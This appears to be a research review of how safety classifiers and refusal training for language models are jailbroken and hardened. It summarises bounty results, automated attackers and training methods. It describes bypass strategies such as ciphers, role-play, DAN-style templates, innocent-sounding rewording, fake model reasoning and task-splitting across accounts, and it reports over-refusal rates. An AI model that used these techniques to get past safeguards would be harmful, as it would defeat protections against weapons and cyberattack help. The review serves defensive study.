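The training made defenders much harder to fool. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the finished model against GPT-Red in scenarios from a public competition that were not used in training. Fewer than 4% of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that used text imitating the model's own reasoning, an especially difficult type, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. According to The Hacker News (2026), that comparison is with GPT-5.5, released four months earlier.

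Some attacks still succeeded after training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some sources of tasks and one whole field out of its training, then tested it on those. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks account for some of the failures, so the true rates may be higher.

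Developers can also search for jailbreaks on a scale that few attackers could match. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work with many different payloads. Private testing favoured malware writers, but an AI developer can do much of that testing before attackers do.

### Teaching a filter to ignore the disguise

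Qi and colleagues applied the same idea to a separate classifier. They started with Qwen3Guard, an open filter that caught an average of 84.7% of harmful prompts across nine test collections. Over 20 rounds, a program disguised prompts to fool the current version of the filter, and the filter then trained on the results. The finished filter, DARWIN-Guard, caught 95.0%. A filter trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final version of the attacking program caught 89.6%, so about half of the improvement came without continued competition between the program and the filter.

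One of the nine collections consists of the forum jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues gathered in 2023. Of the prompts tested from this collection, DARWIN-Guard caught 95.2%, Qwen3Guard caught 80.4%, and Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter from 2024, caught only 31.2%. Old jailbreaks can therefore still work against a filter that wasn't trained to recognise them.

Unlike other methods, this one also disguises harmless prompts. In each round, harmless prompts made up nine tenths of the training examples, and half of those were disguised. Qi and colleagues used the same kinds of disguise on harmful and harmless prompts so that the filter had to detect the payload, avoiding the problem antivirus classifiers had with packing.

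Adding harmless examples, including disguised ones, greatly reduced over-refusal. DARWIN-Guard accepted 80% of harmless test requests designed to resemble harmful ones, compared with 59% for a version without the disguised harmless examples and 25% for a version without any harmless examples. However, it also missed more harmful prompts than either of those versions.

The filter got better at stopping disguises that were not in its training. Qi and colleagues kept some families of attack entirely out of training and used them to write a fixed set of test prompts. An early version of the filter missed 54% of these prompts, and the final version missed 26%. When the attacker's collection of disguises stayed fixed during training, the final filter missed 49%. In a separate test that allowed the attacker up to 60 tries per request, newer attackers still beat older filters, and one from late in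 training succeeded 84% of the time against the earliest saved filter.

Models that had learned to resist the attackers they trained with also had little protection against a different one. Qi and colleagues ran their attacker against models from two earlier projects that had trained attackers and defenders together. It succeeded on between 92% and 100% of requests, again with up to 60 tries each.

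### Did the survivors look more harmless?

Neither project measured whether the attacks that survived looked more innocent than the ones that failed. Wallace and colleagues describe a change in GPT-Red's prompt injections that suggests they might have. Early in training, GPT-Red openly told the model to ignore its instructions. Later it produced more elaborate attacks, including the imitations of the model's own reasoning. This is a form of mimicry, but of a trusted source rather than a harmless request.

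The change can't be attributed to the defenders alone, because training by itself may make an attacker's prompts more elaborate. Wallace and colleagues report that an attacker trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at beating that defender. They don't say whether its attacks were less elaborate than GPT-Red's, which is the comparison needed here.

DARWIN would allow a more direct test, since it requires attacks to keep their harmful intent but does not require them to look plausible. Qi and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and the filter at seven stages. People who didn't know which stage a prompt came from could rate how harmless it looked. If the prompts that passed later filters looked more innocent than those that passed earlier ones, and the same attackers showed no such trend against an unchanged filter, that would be good evidence that the filter caused the trend.

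DARWIN-Guard missed at most 1% of requests in HarmBench and JBB-Behaviors, two standard collections of mostly plain harmful requests, but 26% of the disguised requests from unfamiliar families. This suggests that a disguised request was at least 20 times as likely to pass, though the ratio is only approximate because the requests came from different collections. If people sent equal numbers of plain and disguised requests, more than 95% of those that got past this filter would be disguised, even though it would have stopped about three quarters of the disguised ones.

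## What got past strong classifiers, 2025–2026

A program wrote the attacks on DARWIN-Guard. Anthropic has paid people to attack its classifiers, and published how often they succeeded and what they relied on. These attackers wanted a bounty rather than a weapon, so their choices are only a rough guide to what criminals would do. But they had time, skill and a good reason to find what the classifiers would let through.

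### Written rules and two checks

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a design that starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to block and what to allow. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with purifying restricted ones.

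A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for each category. Anthropic translates and rewords these, combines them with known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate new attacks. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and produce new examples without waiting for real attacks.

An input classifier and an output classifier are trained on the examples. The output classifier re-estimates the danger at every token as the main model writes, so it can cut an answer off partway. But it doesn't receive the request, so a user might get past it by having the model answer in code. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code.

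### What the bounty hunters relied on

About 800 people applied to attack an early version. Anthropic invited 405 of them, and about 183 actively participated. They had ten questions about such weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A language model judged the answers using a checklist for each question, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

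The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. A stricter standard required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave. By that standard, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report seemed at first to succeed completely, but it depended on a software error that kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

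Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner can't fill in the ones that the model won't explain. In a simplified calculation, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all ten steps would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, and an attacker with more time might do better than 60%.

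Participants reported trying many techniques, including role-play, ciphers, gradual escalation and DAN-style templates. The best reports mostly relied on two strategies: rewording the question until it sounded innocent, and getting very long answers, which earn more points on a checklist simply because of their length. None of the successes used the well-known universal jailbreaks that state a harmful aim openly, although these work on models without classifiers.

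One would expect this if the filter favours harmless-looking requests. Sorting could explain it, since people tried openly defiant prompts and those failed. Adaptation could too, since Anthropic had told the participants how the system worked and they could revise their prompts for as long as they liked.

However, Sharma and colleagues think these strategies mainly exploited the grading, and that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. They also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a model with no refusal training, and only about 16% got an answer that met the half-detail standard. They suggest that participants changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the classifiers. If so, the disguise removed part of the harmful request. The sample presumably also includes trial runs and harmless opening messages, though,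 which would not have met the standard on any model.

On the same prompts, refusal training alone lowered the success rate from 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

The early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it too strict for real use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more permissive version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it automatically on 5,681 jailbreak attempts. The attempts used techniques that were not in the classifiers' training data, and all of them worked on a model without safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by about 24%.

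The two main results therefore come from different filters. People spent thousands of hours attacking a filter that nobody could have deployed, while the deployable one was tested automatically on a fixed list of attacks. In that test, *d*, the pass rate of disguised requests, fell from 86% to under 5%. The test contained no plain requests, so it can't show how *d/p* changed, where *p* is the pass rate of plain requests.

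### Judging the answer together with the request

The successor to this system comes closest to a direct test of how changing a filter affects what gets through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the original design further and found it vulnerable to two kinds of attack. One spreads harmful content through harmless text so that the input classifier misses it. The other gets the model to answer in veiled language, which can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question.

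Both attacks are disguises in the ordinary sense, unlike the DAN prompts, which were openly defiant, and both work because neither classifier read the whole conversation. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart also found weaknesses in successive versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including vulnerability to ciphers and universal jailbreaks, and that Anthropic changed the architecture in response.

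Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request alone, then checks the answer alongside the request as the model writes it. Veiled language is easier to recognise next to the question that introduced it, and a request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts combining them.

They then ran similar bounty programmes with eight questions on this system and two later ones. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

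| System | Queries from attackers | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rate roughly halved with the exchange classifier, but 15 weaknesses are too few to show whether it was harder to break. It received about a quarter of the queries in the first two rows. If both systems were equally easy to break, it would have accounted for two or fewer of the 15 about 25% of the time by chance. The comparison looks stronger with the two later systems included, because the three newer systems together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and equal rates would produce a result that low only about 4% of the time. However, Anthropic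 had changed the questions and the payment scheme by the time of the later systems.

Besides reading the request and answer together, the exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers than the old output classifier did, which made the whole system about 50% more expensive to run. It also protected Claude Opus 4, while the old classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the protected model matters little, because earlier tests showed that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

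The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A "linear probe", a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. Because the probe uses the model's own representation of the text, it partly addresses the problem that Wei and colleagues raised, of a safeguard that is worse at interpreting text than the model it protects.

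Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. At the original design's rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 queries. Finding only one is encouraging, but if nothing had improved, there would still be about a one in nine chance of finding one or none.

A system may also have universal jailbreaks that a bounty fails to find. For the system in the third row of the table, participants found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

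The comparison counts attacks by how much they obtained, so it can't show whether the attacks that beat the newer systems were better disguised. It does show that closing two routes for disguised requests didn't lead attackers to find more serious weaknesses elsewhere. If the filters had only pushed people towards better disguises, the count would have been steadier.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

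Disguising a request to get past a filter can make the model's answer less accurate, and so less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two disguises that split up the request and obscured the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first disguise and to 49% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, only slightly worse than the model did with the first disguise.

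Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, had already measured this capability cost more systematically. It takes an expert to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so they used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They made models refuse these questions, got round the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. They define the tax as

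tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

where the jailbroken accuracy includes only attempts that got an answer. This corresponds to *k* in the earlier formula for when disguise pays.

Jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt. One such attack reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics from 94% to about 8%. Attacks of this kind got past Chu and colleagues' eight defences more often than most, so some of the attacks most likely to get past filters may also reduce accuracy the most. But Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

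A 2025 study found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models lost less. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum effort, lost 7.7%.

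The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which a model has to decode before it can answer, and Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A stronger model has less of an advantage when the attack has changed or cluttered the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, which makes the loss look smaller. The 7.7% comes from a model with extended reasoning, which the weaker models did not have. The losses still shrank fairly steadily across most of the tests, so the trend doesn't depend on that one model.

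Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs a lot of reasoning, and 12% on a test that mostly needs recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had to carry out a longer task by itself, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern for harder mathematics.

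The few jailbreaks that get past a good filter matter more than the average over all 28. Zhu and colleagues also sent 25 harmful biology questions to three models protected by Constitutional Classifiers and recorded how often the latest classifier failed to block the exchange. Most of the jailbreaks hardly ever got through, and the table shows the main exceptions.

| Kind of jailbreak | Exchanges not blocked | Loss of accuracy |
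|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search | 92–100% | under 5% |
| A pretext combined with injected instructions | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |

If the model answered every request that the classifier let through, a complex cipher would yield on average between 35% and 61% of a full answer per attempt. The pretext would yield about 72% to 76%, and the automated search at least 87%. There were only 25 questions, so each one changes the share of unblocked exchanges by four percentage points, but the search would still clearly yield the most.

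The UK AI Security Institute introduced this search in February 2026. It finds text to add to a request and leaves the question unchanged, which is probably why the answers are hardly worse. Zhu and colleagues also found that the versions best at fooling the classifier reduced accuracy no more than the others did, so the search avoids the usual trade-off between disguise and answer quality.

The search is an important exception to the idea that strong filters favour requests that look ordinary. A reader could still see the harmful question in such a prompt. The added text disguises it only from the classifier, much as the random changes to malicious PDFs did in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

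Zhu and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, and used harmless questions to estimate how much attacks reduce performance on harmful ones. Even so, they advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance as a safeguard. That seems right for the best attacks, but the ciphers and elaborate rewordings that most people could copy still reduce performance, at least on weaker models.

### When the surviving requests are milder

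Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that deliberately block many probably harmless cybersecurity requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. This rule favours requests that look harmless, but it also means that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may reach only what Anthropic was blocking as a precaution.

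Amazon researchers found a bypass of this kind soon after the release. It got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The US government had restricted exports of Fable 5 after learning of the bypass, so Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but other people can check a comparison with publicly available models.

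Some of the requests that pass a filter with such a wide margin may succeed because they are nearly harmless, not because they are disguised. The same may be true of the reworded questions in the 2025 bounty.

Anthropic retrained the classifier, which then blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### How long an expert needs

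In the formula for when disguise is worthwhile, *C* is the effort the disguise takes. One way to estimate it is to time an expert looking for a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has done this since 2023 and has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. The older one took 10 minutes to break and the newer one over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

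Part of that increase arose because the testers broke the older system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. This is still progress, because the known jailbreaks had stopped working. But once someone shares a new one, the next attacker may again need only minutes. A universal jailbreak also works on many questions, so for someone with 100 questions, seven hours of work comes to about four minutes per question.

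Protection varies widely even within one model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, attributes improvements in protection to engineering effort rather than to more intelligent models. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's GPQA score and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

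The more recent figures mostly concern cyberattacks.

| Model | What the institute's testers achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak that also worked in multi-step tasks | About 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | An extension to some multi-step actions, but not to complete long tasks | About 2 days |
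| GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch | Hours, in some cases |

The Decoder reports the result for GPT-5.5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. SC Media reports the results for Fable 5.

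According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks supported long tasks and did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests. This is closer to the small capability loss seen with the automated search than to the 40% loss in Zhu and colleagues' preliminary experiment. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before launch, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

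These times don't form a trend. The institute warned that its work on Fable 5 was hurried and needed new methods, so the time taken doesn't show how the model compares with others. The testers can also have help that outsiders don't get. In an earlier project on biological misuse, OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some defences so that they could test others separately. Outsiders would probably need longer, especially beginners.

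The times for successful jailbreaks in Anthropic's bounties have a different bias, because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. Four jailbreaks got the original system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own count. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, although the person who found it needed only 30 hours.

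Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks by severity instead. Its draft scale for cyberattacks combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use once known, and how easy it is to obtain. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak mostly reflects how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that took weeks to find can still score high for ease of use if anyone can paste it into a chat window.

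Developers also publish refusal rates on fixed sets of jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't count any requests that separate classifiers might block. But as with Anthropic's automated test in 2025, nobody was adapting the requests to the new model.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Given the UK institute's results, this shows only that they withstood those particular attacks. An attacker with $300 could still find it much easier to switch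 to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro than to find a better disguise for the other two.

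## Judging the answer instead of the wording, 2025–2026

A disguise helps only if the filter's decision depends on how a request is worded. If a filter judged what the answer would enable someone to do, disguised requests would pass no more often than plain ones, and *d/p* would be about 1. This is the main reply to the worry that filters select for disguise. Anthropic's newer classifiers, which read the request and the answer together, are one attempt at such a filter. In 2025, several groups also tried to train the models themselves to judge this way.

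### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much wording affected whether OpenAI's o3 refused a request. Two requests asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Researchers call such requests dual-use because a fireworks company and an attacker could both want the answer.

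OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an alternative called safe-completion training. Every training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illegal activity, and each category has a written policy on which answers are safe. In the first stage, the researchers show a model the request and the policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The researchers then train a new model on the remaining reasoning and answers without showing it the policy, so it has to learn what the policy contains.

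OpenAI had trained o3 in a similar way, except that in o3's examples the model either complied or refused. The new examples add a middle option of giving general information without the details that would make it usable. When even that would be unsafe, the model declines and suggests something else.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

r = h · s

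Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives and well-explained refusals count towards *h*. For example, using invented scores, a detailed dangerous answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1. A general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, so training favours the general explanation.

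Multiplying the scores can still reward an answer that breaks the policy slightly. If the answer is very helpful, with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, it earns 0.45, far more than a bare refusal. This may explain why one model trained this way became slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly mild.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The model was previously supposed to refuse anything that looked too much like a request for advice on wrongdoing, but it is now supposed to judge whether its answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. The exception is that it should refuse users who state a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Users can therefore still get more by hiding their intentions, but in principle only the general information that OpenAI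 would give to anyone.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the kind of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. For part of the study, human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human reviewers' ratings | Refusal training | Safe completions |
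|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled experiment: rated the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated the more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |

An automatic grader also scored answers to about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and made little difference on openly malicious ones. This is what would happen if refusal training had been letting dual-use requests through because of their wording. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, so some of its improvement probably came from something other than safe-completion training.

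In the controlled experiment, the new training made the model more helpful but no safer on 620 requests related to biological risks. Its failures were milder, however. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these requests, 14.7% could do moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A person who successfully disguises a harmful request may therefore get a less useful answer, which adds to the capability lost through the disguise.

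None of this tests the method against people who are trying to beat it, because the requests came from ordinary traffic. OpenAI was still using safe completions in 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example in which GPT-5.5 won't write code that exploits a known software flaw but offers to help find affected systems and document the fix. In the same example, a classifier may flag the request instead, and the user gets no answer. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so combining safe completions with a classifier doesn't make the model secure. A model that judges its own answers can misjudge them, for instance when the answer is in code.

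*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives, but deliberately doesn't change which requests it refuses. If those refusals depend on wording, disguised harmful requests will get through as easily as before.

### When wording and outcome disagree

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, tested whether models judge a request by its wording or its outcome. They blame jailbreaks and over-refusal on the same fault, which they call "consequence-blindness". A model may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process (stop a running program), but answer a dangerous question with a pleasant introduction.

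Their benchmark has 600 requests in 150 groups of four. Each request has a background sentence, which sets the tone, and a question, which determines what an answer would enable. The four requests in a group cover every combination of an alarming or innocent background with a harmful or harmless question. In half of the requests, a harmful question follows an innocent background or a harmless question follows an alarming one, and these show which of the two a model relies on. The table gives the error rates on these mismatched requests for six of the 12 openly released models in the study.

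| Model | Answered harmful questions with an innocent background | Refused harmless questions with an alarming background |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 18% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% |

Models that made few errors of one type tended to make many of the other, as if they differed in how alarming a request had to sound before they refused it.

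But all 12 models took some account of the question, so "blindness" is too strong a word. Their two error rates added up to between 58% and 92%. A model that refused at random would have a total of 100%, however often it refused, and one that went only by the background would get every one of these requests wrong, for a total of 200%.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that training models to reason makes the problem worse, mainly by increasing over-refusal. The results for the two versions of Qwen3-30B fit that conclusion, but four of the six reasoning models they tested refused fewer than 10% of the harmless questions. The main weakness of those four was answering most of the harmful questions.

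The team then built a training set of 4,000 examples in which a model reasons about the consequences of answering before deciding whether to respond. For comparison, they made one set with more general reasoning about safety and another with no reasoning. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Answered harmful questions with an innocent background | Refused harmless questions with an alarming background | Total |
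|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three sets | 60.6% | 26.0% | 86.6% |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 83.6% |
| Reasoning about safety | 19.5% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 69.9% |

On this benchmark, over-refusal doubled compared with the original model, so the abstract's claim that the new data reduces over-refusal is true only in comparison with the other two training sets. Most of the apparent gain in safety came from the model refusing more of everything. Still, the total fell by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 for training on answers alone, so reasoning about consequences did help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. On XSTest, another collection of harmless requests with alarming words, the trained Qwen model answered slightly more requests than the original, and a trained Mistral-7B answered slightly fewer.

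The training also helped against a published attack that rephrases harmful requests in persuasive language. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to 35% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 93% to 23% on Mistral-7B. These reductions are large, but an attack that works a quarter or a third of the time is still practical for anyone who can retry.

Wu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the activity in Qwen2.5-7B's middle layers to tell almost perfectly whether the outcome was harmful, even when the background suggested the opposite. It did less well on the later layers, which are closer to the model's output. So the necessary information was present inside the model, but the model's decision often didn't reflect it. This is a good reason to build filters on a model's internal activity, as Anthropic's latest system does.

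### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

Consistency training removes the need to judge outcomes. A model often refuses a harmful request when someone asks plainly, but answers the same request when it is placed inside a role-play or a long list of innocent questions. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call the disguised version "wrapped". The model's own response to the plain version can serve as the right answer to the wrapped one, so nobody has to write a new answer.

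They took harmful requests, wrapped each in several ways, and kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain version but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. In the simpler method, they trained the model to reply to the wrapped request with the refusal it had given to the plain one. In the other method, they trained the model's internal activity on the wrapped request to match its activity on the plain one, at the points where the two texts are the same. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

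| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained to give the same reply | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained to have the same internal activity | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Matching replies made jailbreaks much less successful, but the model also refused about a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. It had refused 2% of them before. The training examples were all harmful, so a model could do well on them by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Similarly, GPT-3.5 had refused to do a sum inside a known jailbreak, and antivirus classifiers had learned to recognise packers. The decline on XSTest is less certain because it supplied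 only 86 requests.

The effect on over-refusal varied between models. With Gemma 3 27B, the same training reduced attack success on ClearHarm from 76% to 11%. The model answered as many XSTest requests as before, and the share it answered on WildJailbreak fell only from 97% to 89%. Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit over-refusal in these experiments. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training, which is standard practice, would fix it.

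WildJailbreak, a training set that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2024, was an earlier version of that remedy. It contains harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, each in plain and disguised forms. Because the disguised requests include both harmful and harmless ones, a model can't learn to refuse requests just because they are disguised. Qi and colleagues later used the same idea to reduce over-refusal in DARWIN-Guard.

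Consistency training helps only when the model already responds correctly to the plain request. If the model answers a harmful plain request, the training would teach it to answer every wrapped version too, so Irpan and colleagues removed such cases. The method also doesn't help when the plain request already looks legitimate, like the engineering question that o3 answered.

### When an honest user would send the same request

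The bypass that Amazon researchers found in Claude Fable 5 is an example of this. Fortune (2026) reports security expert Katie Moussouris's account that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but wrote repairs when the researchers simply asked it to fix the code, a request programmers make routinely.

Judging the answer doesn't settle whether a model should repair a security flaw, because the repair also shows where the flaw was. The code's owner needs the repair, but it could help someone attack systems that still run the old version.

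If an attacker and a legitimate user send the same words, a filter that sees only the text has to treat them alike. For that request,

attacker's pass rate = 100% − over-refusal rate

When attackers and legitimate senders submit the same text, a filter that refuses 5% of the legitimate senders lets 95% of the attackers through. Better training can't change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups.

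Whether to refuse everyone then depends on the stakes. If one sender in 1,000 is an attacker, refusing all 1,000 is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does more damage than 999 legitimate answers do good. That is easy to believe of a step towards a biological weapon, but usually not of a code repair. Safe completions make the choice less all-or-nothing, since everyone can have the general part of the answer, but the model still can't give the details to some people and not others.

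An attacker can also divide a harmful task into parts that legitimate users ask for every day, as some criminals do. A filter that judges each answer separately then passes them all. A filter that reads the whole conversation may detect the purpose, as o3 did in Xin and colleagues' tests, but not if the attacker splits the parts across different accounts or models.

Gradual escalation is easier to catch. Yuan and colleagues describe how attackers often begin with a plausible pretext, such as coursework, and a general discussion, then steer the model towards quantities and tools. The later answers are harmful in themselves, so a filter that judges answers has a fair chance of stopping them.

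### A proof that some prompts defeat every fast filter

Requests that differ from legitimate ones can still be impossible to tell apart from them in practice. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this for filters that check prompts, under these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its designers may send the model test prompts while they build it, but it has no access to the model's internals.
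- The filter has to let through nearly all the prompts from some source of innocent ones, and this source produces a great variety of prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that anyone can set quickly but that take a long, predictable time to solve. Cryptographers have proposed several, and most doubt that there is a shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem then implies that for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a method of writing prompts that make it produce harmful answers. No filter of this type can distinguish those prompts from the innocent ones, and writing either kind takes about the same computing time.

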